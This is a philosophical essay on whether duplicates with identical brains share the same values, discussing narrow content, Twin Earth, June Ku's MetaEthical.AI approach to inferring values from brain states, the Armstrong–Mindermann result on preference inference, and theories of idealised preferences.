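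### The thermostat and the heater

The same dispute came up in the discussion under Ku's 2021 talk. A commenter asked what it could mean for a brain state to play the right role when our desires concern the real world and not just our brains. The commenter gave the example of a simple thermostat, in which a metal spring bends with the temperature and opens or closes a switch. We can't say what the thermostat aims at until we know whether the switch runs a heater or an air conditioner. If the switch closes whenever the room drops below 20 degrees, a heater will bring a cold room back to 20, but an air conditioner will make it colder. We would also need to know the wiring to tell whether two such thermostats were working together or against each other.

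The commenter thinks the same goes for people. Suppose the first human a new superintelligence finds is "wireheaded", with a device directly stimulating the brain's pleasure centres. The superintelligence might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states. If it first found humans in their ancestral environment, it might conclude that they value nutritious food or healthy babies. The commenter says the brains in both cases are "basically the same" and only the world they are hooked up to is different.

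This second example fails the duplicate test, because a brain flooded with artificial pleasure is in a very different state from one stalking a deer. Any conclusion an observer draws also doesn't settle what the person values, since the observer may be wrong. To get real duplicates, we would have to compare the two brains just before the device comes on in one of them, and it is far from clear that they want different things at that point. The thermostat is a better example, because two springs can be alike.

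Ku replies that the simplest systems with beliefs and desires refer only to their own sensory states, while more complex systems refer to outside things because of the way they reason. On her view, a brain's states are about "the cause of this and that sensory state" if taking them that way explains the brain's workings and behaviour better than taking them to be about the sensory state alone. She suggests that one such kind of reasoning follows the axioms of Judea Pearl's causal models, which represent what would happen if someone intervened to change one thing.

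Suppose a surgeon crosses the nerves in Karin's right arm, so that whenever she reaches for a cup she knocks it away. Seen from outside, she now drives cups away, just as the rewired thermostat drives the temperature down. But she will be dismayed and try her left hand. Her brain represents where the cup should end up separately from the movement meant to get it there, so the movement can fail to achieve what she represents. The thermostat has no such separate representation, and only its wiring can give it a goal. So Ku seems right to resist the comparison between Karin and the thermostat.

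The commenter accepted much of her reply but asked for *whom* the explanation was meant to be better. A being that could predict every particle in a brain from the laws of physics would have no use for beliefs and desires. The commenter would want to tell such a being, "model me according to my own standards for intentionality", meaning standards for what counts as having a thought about something. A person's values would depend on who was interpreting her if the interpreter's standards were the right ones, but if the right standards are her own, they can be part of her brain.

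### What Oscar and his twin share

Ku's answer to Twin Earth relies on *intensions*. An intension is roughly a function from possible worlds to what a term refers to in each. As she points out, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may refer to exactly the same animals, but they differ in meaning. Their intensions differ because some possible animals have a heart and no kidneys. She holds that an intension explains how a term comes to refer to what it does and, unlike the referent, does not depend on the outside world.

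With a word like "water" we have to be careful about which function we mean. Two-dimensional semantics, whose best-known defenders are David Chalmers and Frank Jackson, uses two. For this purpose, Twin Earth is not another planet but a way that our own planet might have turned out:

| If the thinker's own world has | "water" refers, in a world with lakes of H2O, to | "water" refers, in a world with lakes of XYZ, to |
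|---|---|---|
| lakes of H2O | H2O | H2O, which is not in the lakes |
| lakes of XYZ | XYZ, which is not in the lakes | XYZ |

Each row begins with a supposition about the thinker's own world. The top row describes how Oscar uses "water". Since his own lakes hold H2O, he can truly say that if they had held XYZ instead, they would not have held water. The bottom row describes how Twin Oscar uses the word. The rows give *wide* content, which differs between the two men. But both men have the same diagonal, from top left to bottom right, which pairs each world with what "water" refers to if that world is the thinker's own. This diagonal is their *narrow* content, the part of what they think that duplicates must share.

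Chalmers has a method for finding a person's narrow content. We give her a complete description of a possible world, ask her to suppose that it is the actual one, and see what she would conclude by reasoning alone. For example, if the description implies that the stuff in the lakes is XYZ, both Oscar and his twin would conclude that water is XYZ. The descriptions must not use words such as "water", which mean different things on the two planets. The method involves some idealising, because it depends on what a person would conclude if she reasoned well from more information than anyone could hold in mind. But she and her duplicate would receive the same information, all of it as hypotheses, so neither would learn from it which world she lives in.

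We can treat desires similarly, by asking how good each situation would be for the person's purposes if it were her own. A situation must be a world together with a place in it, as in Lewis's treatment of "I" and "now", because "the stuff in the lakes around here" refers to different stuff in different places. If Karin gives a score of 10 to a situation in which the trees her neighbours call "elms" survive, her duplicate does too. This may also work for Tomas's love for his daughter in particular. If an impostor replaced her, he would want his daughter back, and "the girl I have brought up" refers to her, not the impostor.

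Even apart from saving the brain-only thesis, there is good reason to want narrow content. In an example of Saul Kripke's, a Frenchman called Pierre grows up believing that "Londres" is pretty. He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English there, and decides that "London" is not pretty, never realising that the two names refer to the same city. Suppose he also longs to live in Londres and to get out of London. In terms of wide content, he wants both to live in a city and to leave it, but he couldn't discover this conflict just by thinking carefully. His narrow desires are consistent. This matters for Ku, whose program looks for a coherent decision algorithm in each brain. If it used only wide content, Pierre would seem irrational when he simply doesn't know that Londres is London.

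### Whether narrow content is good for anything

Burge doubts that we need narrow content. In 1987 Fodor defended it with a version of the argument from behaviour. Oscar and his twin would do the same things in the same place, so the same content should explain what they do. Burge answers that causes can act locally even if we classify them by their surroundings, and that we usually judge a thing's powers relative to its normal environment, as we do with hearts. By 1995 Fodor no longer thought psychology had much use for narrow content. But this is no reason to think it doesn't exist, and a defender of the brain-only thesis wants it only to say what duplicates have in common.

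A harder problem is how to state the narrow content of anything. For "water", we might try "the clear liquid that falls from the sky and fills the lakes". But people on another planet may use "liquid" for a very fine powder, so "liquid" has wide content too and must be replaced by a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if we keep going, we may have to fall back on coloured shapes, or on a person's own sensory inputs and behaviour. Ku starts at that level in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, where the basic elements of thought are sense data that refer to their own occurrence, and all other content consists of logical and causal combinations of these. This stops the regress, but it is hard to see how to build a wish for one's daughter to be happy from such combinations.

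The most thorough attack is Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne's book *Narrow Content* (2018). Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, summarise its thesis as the claim that every view of this kind is either false or "pointless". The book allows that we can assign contents to thoughts so that duplicates' thoughts always have the same content. To be useful, though, a content should at least settle, together with the thinker's circumstances, whether the thought is true. The thought "I am in room 250" may be true for only one of two duplicates, but this poses no problem if the circumstances include who is thinking and when.

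Mirror Man, however, has a brain with two symmetrical halves, each containing the thought "Kit is human". In the left half, "Kit" refers to a person standing on his left, and in the right half it refers to a wax figure on his right. The thoughts match in every inner respect, so they must have the same narrow content. They also belong to the same man at the same time, but only one is true. He could also have two desires for Kit to have a long life, one about the person and one about the wax figure. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne consider adding further circumstances, such as location, and find new counterexamples. In the end we would have to count the individual thought itself among the circumstances, which they regard as an extreme form of relativism.

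Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, calls the argument "a formidable stumbling-block" for internalists. Some philosophers reply that the two halves don't really match, or that they are two agents, but the book has other examples that these replies don't answer. Chalmers suggests letting a thought's content depend on internal facts that include *which* particular thought it is. He thinks this would be "internalist enough to be interesting", but it doesn't help here, because exact duplicates could then differ in content.

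A better reply for our purposes is to assign content to whole agents rather than to single thoughts. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne argued in the book that content assigned this way couldn't explain what people want narrow content to explain. They later conceded that some of these criticisms were not decisive, and that Mirror Man "would not pose a threat" to one version of the idea, though they think other threats remain. The formula in the brain-only thesis already assigns one set of values to each agent. Mirror Man is a single agent with a single brain, so he can't be a pair of duplicates with different values. We can't tell from his values, described in this way, which of his two desires made him turn his head, but that is a question about explaining his behaviour, and the thesis can leave it open.

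The reply still depends on a workable account of narrow content for whole agents. In *Reply to Speaks*, the critics Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2021) say that Chalmers's programme is widely regarded as the best hope for narrow content. The programme needs a vocabulary for describing worlds without words like "water" and "liquid", and several philosophers doubt that there is one.

### Ku's extension step

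Narrow values alone are not enough for Ku, because she wants to combine the values of different people. Suppose Karin wants "the dog next door" to stop barking and her neighbour wants "my dog" to be free to bark. They think of the animal in different ways, and nothing in either brain shows that it is the same dog. Ku's summary in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* therefore includes a step she calls "extension". Each brain's rational utility function initially uses the brain's own expressions. Before comparing people, the program replaces these expressions with the things in the world they refer to.

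We can write the two stages separately:

*narrow(x) = f(brain(x))*

*wide(x) = g(narrow(x), setting(x))*

Here setting(x) covers the agent's surroundings, including the past surroundings in which it acquired its concepts. The first line gives the same result for Oscar and his twin. The second turns Oscar's preference into one for H2O and his twin's into one for XYZ. We should want this dependence on the world, because a planner who skipped the second line might infer from their identical brains that Karin and her duplicate want the same trees, and then plant elms for the one who wanted beeches.

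The step can go wrong if we apply it to one expression at a time. There are no witches for the farmer's desire to keep witches out to refer to, so the desire might disappear, even though it governs much of what he does. Pierre would end up with strong preferences both for living in a city and for leaving that same city. It seems better to convert whole situations, and to ask how good Pierre would find one in which Londres and London are the same place. He may already be disposed to weigh his childhood dream against his dreary street in a particular way, and his duplicate would weigh them the same way. Ku's first version also assumes that the program already has the right ontology, an inventory of what the world contains, perhaps from an oracle or from the AI's own model. If the inventory had no entry for elms, the program could not connect Karin's wish to them, however accurately it had read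 her brain.

### The version that survives

The brain-only thesis is false for wide values if Putnam or Burge is right. Their arguments are persuasive at least for people who care about a natural kind for its own sake or defer to others about what they mean. The claim that can survive is that *duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same narrow values*. An agent's narrow values specify how good each possible situation would be for its purposes if that situation were its own. People who agree with Davidson or Millikan about Swampman will reject even this claim about duplicates, as will externalists who think all content is wide.

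Even they can accept a weaker claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that narrowness can be a matter of degree, because a content may be the same for all duplicates within some limited range of surroundings. If we compare only duplicates with the same natural kinds around them, the same language community and the same kind of past, none of the cases above gives a reason to think they want different things. Tomas and his duplicate can meet all these conditions. They speak the same language, learned it in the same way, and mean the same by "piano" and "music". So a difference in what their words and thoughts were about at the start does not explain why their final preferences diverge during their year of reflection.

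## Reading values off a brain

A scan of Tomas's brain would show cells, chemicals and electrical activity, but not a credence of 0.9 that the soundboard is cracked or a preference for an uncluttered house. If duplicates share their credences and preferences, some rule must determine both from the brain's physical state alone. June Ku's MetaEthical.AI project contains an explicit attempt at such a rule.

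### A worm with three brain states

Ku starts from a causal model of the brain, in which each state depends on the previous state and on the inputs. Her program then searches for a decision algorithm and a map from brain states to the algorithm's states.

Imagine a worm whose whole brain is a single cell with a low, middle or high voltage. Only two inputs can reach it, a sweet smell on the left and one on the right.

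| Voltage now | After a smell on the left | After a smell on the right | What the worm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | middle | low | turns right |
| middle | high | low | stays put |
| high | high | middle | turns left |

We can read the voltage as the worm's credence that there is sugar on its left rather than its right, with low voltage meaning 0.1, middle 0.5 and high 0.9. Suppose sugar is worth 10 to the worm and turning itself is worth −6. At high voltage, a left turn has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 6 = 3, which is better than staying put at 0. At middle voltage, either turn has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1, so staying put is better. This reading correctly predicts all three movements.

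It also has to get the changes right. Suppose the voltage is middle and a smell arrives on the left. If we follow the brain first, the voltage rises to high, which the map translates as a credence of 0.9. If we translate first, the worm has a credence of 0.5. Suppose it treats a smell on the left as nine times as likely when the sugar is on the left. By Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising credences in the light of evidence, it should then move to 0.9. Both routes end in the same place. Ku requires this for every brain state s and every input i:

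*map(brain-step(s, i)) = decision-step(map(s), i)*

Here brain-step is the physical change that the input causes, and decision-step is the change that the decision algorithm prescribes.

This requirement is too easy to meet if the algorithm can have any rules. Suppose we swap two labels, so that middle voltage means 0.9 and high voltage means 0.5. The two routes still agree, provided the worm's rule is to lose confidence when it smells what it expected. So Ku needs a way to choose among the maps that pass. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* lists four criteria. The map should compress the description of how the brain's states lead to one another. The credences it assigns should be coherent, both with the laws of probability and with the causal models that the brain represents. The agent should be instrumentally rational, meaning it does what serves its preferences, including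 higher-order ones. And the map should be ambitious, explaining as much of the brain as possible.

The swapped labels fail on coherence. Ambition is necessary because a reading that covered only Tomas's blinking could be short and coherent but would have nothing to do with pianos. Compression hardly matters for the worm, whose table has only six transitions. A table for a human brain would be extremely long, and a set of beliefs and wants that reproduced a good part of it would be much shorter.

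The criteria can conflict even in the worm. If its voltage is already high and it smells sugar on the left again, a coherent agent would raise its credence from 0.9 to about 0.99. The worm has no state for 0.99 and stays at 0.9, so the most natural interpretation makes it slightly incoherent. People have many biases, so interpreting them will mean tolerating more incoherence, and Ku's program must set how much to accept for a given gain in compression. It also requires a measure of compression. An obvious candidate is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description, but no general method can calculate it. In the discussion of *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku says that this is the only uncomputable part of her code she knows of, and that a finite approximation could replace it.

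### Inputs that never come

A loose enough rule could assign Tomas's values to a rock. In 1988 Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. Radiation and gravity from a rock's surroundings keep altering it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same state twice. Between 12:00 and 12:07, we can label its states in the first minute A, those in the second B, those in the third A again, and so on, so that the rock runs through the sequence ABABABA. With other labels, the same seven minutes could match seven minutes in which Tomas decides to sell the piano, and a rule that allowed such labels would imply that the rock wants to sell one too.

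Chalmers (1996) replies in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that a system implements a computation only if it would make the right transition for every state and input, including those that never occur. If a piano restorer had telephoned at 12:03, Tomas would have reconsidered, whereas the rock would have gone through the same states. Even the transitions the rock did make were a matter of luck, because on a slightly warmer day it would have passed through different states.

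Chalmers finds loopholes in his own condition. A system with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it can satisfy the condition for any computation without inputs. Computations with inputs are harder to fake, but it can still be done. He compares a machine that always prints zero with one that goes through a long test of whether each number it receives is prime, then prints zero either way. If we add a dial and a record of past inputs to the first machine, it counts as testing for primes under his condition.

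His remedy is to require that the computation's states have parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the parts do. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), he considers a computation with 1,000 parts that can each take ten values. A system must satisfy at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ conditions to implement it, so a rock will not implement it by accident.

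Ku adopts Chalmers's account, and her program examines a brain's responses to all possible inputs. If Tomas would grow fond of Schubert after a year of listening, the data include that disposition from the start, even if he never hears any Schubert. At this stage, at least, the program doesn't need information about his actual surroundings, such as whether he has a musical relative.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, denies that unrealised possibilities can matter in this way. He revives a weaker version of Putnam's argument and concludes that a system's functional organisation can never explain its feelings and visual experiences. It does seem odd that how a headache feels should depend on what would have happened if the phone had rung. Preferences are different, because preferring tea to coffee is partly a matter of what one would do if offered both.

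### Preferences or mistakes

Knowing what someone would do in every situation is not enough to tell what she wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) imagine an observer who has this knowledge, and they model the person as two parts. A reward function R represents her preferences by giving a number to each action in each situation. A planner p contains all her skill, biases and blunders, and turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. A pair (p, R) fits her if p(R) is the policy she follows.

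"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first proves that *any* reward function fits any behaviour, since we can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the agent's policy regardless. So whatever policy someone follows to help the agent, some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

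The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. But suppose Karin picks tea over coffee unless the menu lists coffee first, in which case she takes coffee. On a sensible reading, R gives tea 1 and coffee 0, and her planner adds 2 to whichever drink comes first and picks the higher total. With tea first, the totals are 3 and 0, so she has tea. With coffee first, coffee wins by 2 to 1. Now define a second planner, −p, which reverses the signs of whatever reward function it receives and then proceeds exactly like p. If we give it the reversed preferences −R, the two reversals cancel:

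*−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)*

On this second reading, Karin prefers coffee but is so bad at getting what she wants that she usually ends up with tea. The two readings predict the same choice from every menu she could see, and a program for the second is only a couple of minus signs longer. But someone who wrongly accepted the second reading would take away her tea, thinking they were helping her.

Some absurd readings are even simpler than the sensible one. Karin might have no preferences and just behave as she does, or she might only ever want to do whatever she is about to do. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that such readings are among the simplest that fit, given a "reasonable" programming language. The language has to be reasonable because a program's length depends on it, and someone could invent a language in which the true reading was a single symbol. They also argue, less formally,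 that any realistic reading is complicated, since it has to specify such things as why an irrelevant number sways people's offers more for chocolate than for wine.

They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or how rational people are, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. They infer that humans already share some of them, since humans often agree about what other people want.

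### Looking inside

The theorem concerns behaviour, but Ku's program can use the brain's whole causal structure. Chalmers's two machines print the same zeros, but opening them would show that only one was doing arithmetic. Karin presumably has processes in her brain by which she recalls how tea tastes, compares it with coffee and changes her plan on hearing that the milk is off. A reading on which she wants nothing leaves all these processes unexplained, and so does badly on ambition.

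The reading with two reversals is harder to rule out. Suppose a group of cells in Karin's brain fires faster for tea than for coffee, and she takes whichever drink makes the cells fire faster. We can label the firing rate "liking" and conclude that she picks what she likes most, or label it "disliking" and conclude that she picks what she dislikes most. Both labels fit the activity of every cell. Ku's criterion of instrumental rationality rules out the second label, because it implies that Karin reliably does what is worst by her own values. But this criterion is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and more brain scans would not justify it. Ku's approach is therefore consistent with the theorem, which shows that an assumption of this kind is necessary.

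Few people would object to using the assumption to reject the idea that Karin hates tea. Using it is more doubtful for a man who gambles away his wages every Friday and is miserable every Saturday. If we insist that he is rational, we have to conclude that he loves gambling more than he minds the misery. His brain may contain evidence against this, for example if it represents Saturday in detail but a habit overrides that representation before he acts. Ku also requires rationality with respect to higher-order preferences, and the man may have a higher-order preference against his habit. Attributing both a wish for thrift and a compulsion to him might then explain more of his brain than attributing a simple love of gambling. Whether this is true of actual gamblers is an empirical question.

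### "Better explanation" for whom?

Ku determines which physical states count as beliefs and desires by combining Chalmers's account with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means explaining a system by treating it as a rational agent. A commenter on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* asked whom such explanations were better for, and suggested thinking of preferences as "in our model of the human" rather than in the human.

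Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and an experiment in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Anyone who divides Karin's behaviour into preferences and mistakes will therefore be influenced by their own culture and history. The interpreter is outside Karin's head, so her values seem to depend partly on an external fact.

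Whether it has depends on how we choose the standard of interpretation. Let S be the standard, including how much each of Ku's criteria counts and which programming language measures compression:

*values(x) = f(brain(x), S)*

If S, like the laws of nature, is the same for every brain, duplicates have the same values. Similarly, a statistician chose the formula for body mass index, but two people with the same height and weight have the same index wherever they live. If two readings of Karin score equally well, it may be indeterminate which gives her values, but it will be indeterminate in the same way for her duplicate.

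If S varies with the agent's surroundings, the thesis fails. Suppose we interpreted each person by her neighbours' standards. Karin's neighbours regard taking the first drink on the menu as a silly slip, while her duplicate's neighbours regard it as good manners towards the host. Karin and her duplicate would then have different values despite having identical brains, since Karin would just like tea and her duplicate would also care about being polite.

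Even a standard that is the same for everyone can make the reading depend on a person's surroundings, if the interpreter has to take them into account. Many philosophers think that a good interpreter should be charitable and make most of a person's beliefs true. Ku, in a comment about consciousness, wants a compelling reason before interpreting someone as talking falsely nearly all the time. But whether a belief is true usually depends on the world, so an interpreter who maximised true beliefs might read Karin one way and her duplicate another. Ku's first post lists charity among the program's aims, but the reading can depend on the brain alone only if charity means coherence and rationality, as in her list of criteria, and not truth.

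The program can't begin with the agent's own standards, which the commenter preferred, because it needs some standard before it can find them. It could use a fixed standard to discover how Karin interprets people, and then interpret her again by her own standards. The same procedure would give the same result for her duplicate. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgements of their own values shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions, so there may be no single set of standards to find.

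Fixing S has a price, which is that another choice of S might have given Tomas different values, and his brain doesn't determine which choice is correct. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, is open about this in a rival method that treats each utility function u as a hypothesis about a physical structure:

*P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure)*

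P(structure | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have picked this structure. It is high only if the structure promotes u better than most others would. Entropy increases around Karin's brain, for example, but this is no sign that she values entropy, because it increases around nearly everything. P(u) is the plausibility of u in advance, which might be greater for simpler functions. Oesterheld calls this prior "ultimately subjective". Two interpreters with different priors could therefore disagree about what Tomas wants without either being mistaken. A defender of the brain-only thesis can accept this by using the same prior for everyone, but there would still be no uniquely correct account of what Tomas wants.

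Oesterheld's method conflicts with the thesis in another way. It counts the time at which a structure exists as part of the evidence, so identical structures at different times can have different utility functions. He includes the time because otherwise a structure could not care about itself without caring equally about all its duplicates. Lewis's treatment of "I" solves this problem more simply, since it lets each duplicate care about itself while all of them share one utility function.

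### One circuit in two banks

Some philosophers, including Oron Shagrir and Thomas Bontly, hold that a system's environment partly determines which computation it performs. If they are right, Karin and her duplicate might have different decision algorithms even under a fixed standard.

A small circuit shows why somemight think an agent's values depend on more than its brain. It has two inputs and one output, each with a low, medium or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If only a high voltage means "yes", the output is "yes" exactly when both inputs are, so the circuit computes AND. If a medium voltage also means "yes", the output is "yes" when at least one input is, so the circuit computes OR. Suppose two banks use copies of this circuit to control their vault locks, and each bank has two managers who each send a low or high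 signal. One bank's lock opens only at high voltage, while the other's also opens at medium. The first circuit seems to check that both managers approve, and the second that at least one does, even though the circuits are identical and only the locks differ.

Chalmers would say that both circuits compute both functions. On his account, any complex system implements many computations at once, so none of them is *the* computation it performs. He accepts that implementation is "interest-relative" only in the sense that our interests determine which computation we attend to. Whether a system implements a given computation is objective, and the lock doesn't affect it. His definition also doesn't mention what a system's states represent, so even if Putnam and Burge are right that content depends on the surroundings, that dependence can't enter through the definition.

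Shagrir's *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* draws an awkward consequence from this reply. If implementing the right computation is enough for having a mind, a system that implements several such computations at once might have several minds. Similarly, one brain might implement both a decision algorithm that favours tea and one that favours coffee. Something would have to determine which algorithm gives the agent's values, and an externalist will propose that the brain's surroundings do.

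Ku's criteria can make the selection without them. In both banks, the circuit's full three-valued function scores higher on ambition than AND, which doesn't distinguish low from medium, and OR, which doesn't distinguish medium from high. In a human brain, with billions of parts that constrain one another, two very different algorithms that score equally well on all four criteria should be rare, though nobody has proved this. An externalist can fairly object that the three-valued function doesn't explain why the vault opened, because we have to mention the lock to explain that. But the brain-only thesis needs only a reading that duplicate brains share, and a fuller account can explain events outside the brain.

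Chalmers himself accepts that some mental properties, such as knowledge, depend partly on the environment. A perfect reading of Tomas's brain on Friday could therefore show that he is confident the soundboard is cracked beyond repair and wants to sell the piano for that reason, without showing that he is wrong about the soundboard.

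## Adding true information: when facts about the world change what an agent ideally wants

If Tomas and his duplicate each learn the truth about his own piano, they may do different things with it. This is a problem for the brain-only thesis only if the truth also changes what each ultimately wants, and many theories of idealised preferences allow true information to do that.

### One brain in two worlds

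Take an agent with brain b, improve it in some stated way, for example by telling it every relevant truth about its world w, and see what it then wants. Call the result I(b, w). Here w includes the agent's own place in the world, so duplicates in different cities have different w's even on the same planet. A philosopher who identifies values with idealised preferences accepts this equation for every agent x:

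*values(x) = I(brain(x), world(x))*

Now suppose that, for at least one brain b, there are two worlds with our laws of nature in which the results differ, so that I(b, w1) ≠ I(b, w2). Let Anna have brain b in w1 and let her duplicate have it in w2. Then:

*values(Anna) = I(b, w1) ≠ I(b, w2) = values(Anna's duplicate)*

Two agents with identical brains have different values, and one such case is enough to make the brain-only thesis false. To keep both the thesis and the equation, a defender has to show that, for each brain b, I(b, w) is the same in every world w where that brain could exist.

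Neither woman has to learn anything for this to happen. Anna's values today depend on what she *would* want if she knew certain facts, and those facts are already different for her duplicate. A year in a standard sealed room would make w irrelevant, but only because it would leave false beliefs uncorrected.

### Gin and petrol

In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams (1981) describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes the stuff in front of him is gin, when it is petrol. Williams finds it odd to say that the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. But if the man did drink it, he would be acting rationally given his false belief.

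Give the man a duplicate whose bottle does hold gin. Suppose that drinking gin is worth 1 to each of them, drinking petrol −10 and drinking nothing 0, and that each has a credence of 0.99 that his bottle holds gin. At this point, drinking has the same expected value for both:

*0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89*

That is better than 0, so both men want to drink. Then each learns what is in his bottle.

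| What it is worth to him | Both men, before | The duplicate, who learns it is gin | Williams's man, who learns it is petrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking from the bottle | 0.89 | 1 | −10 |
| Drinking nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drinking gin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drinking petrol | −10 | −10 | −10 |

One man now wants to drink from his bottle and the other doesn't. If values included preferences between acts, this pair would refute the thesis. But the information only changed each man's credence that his bottle contains gin, from 0.99 to 1 or 0, and didn't change how much he values gin or petrol. Williams points out that we can describe the desire of the man with petrol either as a desire to drink what is in this bottle or as a desire to drink gin. The first desire depends on his false belief, so it disappears when he learns the truth. He still wants gin, but now knows that this bottle won't satisfy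 that desire.

Both men also have their own reason to want the information. If a man could read the label first, he would expect to drink with probability 0.99 and otherwise to leave the bottle alone, which is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. That is 0.10 more than his best choice without reading the label, so he has reason to look before he knows what it says. We can therefore explain why his informed preference should count for more than his uninformed one without appealing to a standard outside his head.

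### Information that changes ends

Many philosophers think that information can do more than this. Williams himself says that someone who imagines a development more concretely may lose his desire for it, and that imagination can also create new desires.

The philosopher Richard Brandt considered a desire rational if it would survive what he called "cognitive psychotherapy". Don Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes this as roughly the greatest possible criticism and correction of the desire by facts and logic. David Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's case of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. The professor would already prefer the new job if the thought of leaving Harvard didn't appal him, and cognitive psychotherapy might well extinguish this aversion.

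An aversion can fade without any belief being corrected. A man who is afraid of dogs may lose his fear after some months around gentle ones, even if he knew from the first day that they didn't bite. Suppose the professor's former colleagues in Los Angeles are happy there, and his aversion would fade in a similar way if he learned this and kept it vividly in mind for long enough. His duplicate also has former colleagues in Los Angeles, but they are miserable, and dwelling on that would leave his aversion as strong as ever. Neither man has heard the news yet, and each wants to stay at Harvard for its own sake, not because he expects to be happier. With full information, the professor would want to leave and his duplicate would want to stay, so their final preferences would differ even though nobody had drugged or deceived either of them.

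It is tempting to reply that the professor must have cared about happiness all along. We can test this by asking him, before he hears anything, to *suppose* that his colleagues are happy, and to say what he wants if that is so. If he would rather go in that case, the news only tells him which case he is in. If he would still rather stay, but wants to leave once he has dwelt on the news, the news has changed what he wants. Let U(o | w) stand for how much he now wants an outcome o on the supposition that w is the actual world, and let I(b, w)(o) stand for how much he would want it after learning that w is actual. Learning leaves his ends alone if, for every o and w:

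*I(b, w)(o) = U(o | w)*

The gin drinkers pass this test because both would already refuse the bottle if they supposed it held petrol, but Brandt's professor, as described, fails it.

### Railton's informed adviser

Peter Railton's theory is about what is good for a person, but many accounts of idealised preferences are modelled on it. He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full information about himself and his circumstances, which turns him into A+. In the passage that *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes, Railton then asks what A+ would want his ordinary self to want if he were in A's place.

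He doesn't simply ask what A+ wants, because improving a person can remove a need that the actual person has. A man with a strange rash should see a doctor, even though a fully informed version of him would already know what the rash is and have no wish to see one.

In Railton's example, Lonnie feels ill and wants milk. Lonnie+ knows that clear liquids would help and milk would not, so he wants Lonnie to want clear liquids. This is like the case of gin and petrol, because the information concerns only the means to Lonnie's health. Xuanpu Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, replaces Lonnie's case with one about ends. David is miserable in a foreign country and feels like turning on the radio, though only boring news is on. He doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang assumes that listening to music is good for David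 for its own sake, so that David+ would want him to go, and asks what could explain why David+ would want this.

One explanation is that David already loves music and just doesn't know about the festival. The other is that he doesn't love music now but would come to love it if he were better informed. Zhuang thinks both explanations are a problem for Railton's view. If David's present love of music explains his good, then his good depends on his state of mind, whereas Railton wants it to be independent. If only David+ loves music, it is hard to see why that should give the actual David, who may not enjoy the festival at all, any reason to go.

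Defenders of the brain-only thesis accept that David's values depend on his state of mind, so they can readily accept that he loved music all along. They have a problem only if information would instead give him a new love, and would give his duplicate in another town a different one.

### Imagining an option and learning a fact

Some information is the same for duplicates wherever they live. David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1989) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Lewis requires the idealised person to have completely accurate powers of imagination, so that they grasp what an option would be like, but he does not require them to know every truth, as David Sobel notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009).

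David's duplicate may live in a town with no festival, so the two men can't both learn that there is one nearby. But both can learn what it would be like to sit in a field and listen to a string quartet. That depends on how their brains respond to certain sounds, which we can specify in the same way for both. If both men imagine the same fully described possibilities in the same order, they will end up with the same preferences, so I(b, w) will not vary with w.

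An idealisation of this kind can change final preferences deeply without contradicting the brain-only thesis. A man who has never seen the point of chamber music may come to love it, but so will any duplicate who imagines the same things. The thesis can fail only when the agent's actual surroundings determine what it imagines or learns. The professor's idealised preferences, for example, depend on which news from Los Angeles is true. If he and his duplicate each imagined both the happy colleagues and the miserable ones, without knowing which were real, this difference between them would disappear.

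The drawback of this arrangement is that someone must choose the list of possibilities, and that choice may affect what both men ideally want. Neither man can learn from the list what is in his bottle, either. A sensible idealisation would therefore separate imagination from factual correction. It could use imagination to improve an agent's ends, and then use the facts to work out what would serve those ends.

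### Letting facts affect only the means

A stricter policy is to use information to correct only the agent's beliefs, not its final preferences. The agent's brain then determines its utilities for outcomes, and the world determines only which acts would bring about the best outcomes. Agents with identical brains must therefore have the same values, though they may choose different bottles.

The philosopher Donald Hubin has defended a view of this kind, which gives authority only to a person's actual intrinsic desires. Suppose a woman gets what she thought she wanted and finds that she doesn't care for it. As Sobel explains, on Hubin's view her disappointment is only evidence that she never wanted it for its own sake, which was already true before she found out.

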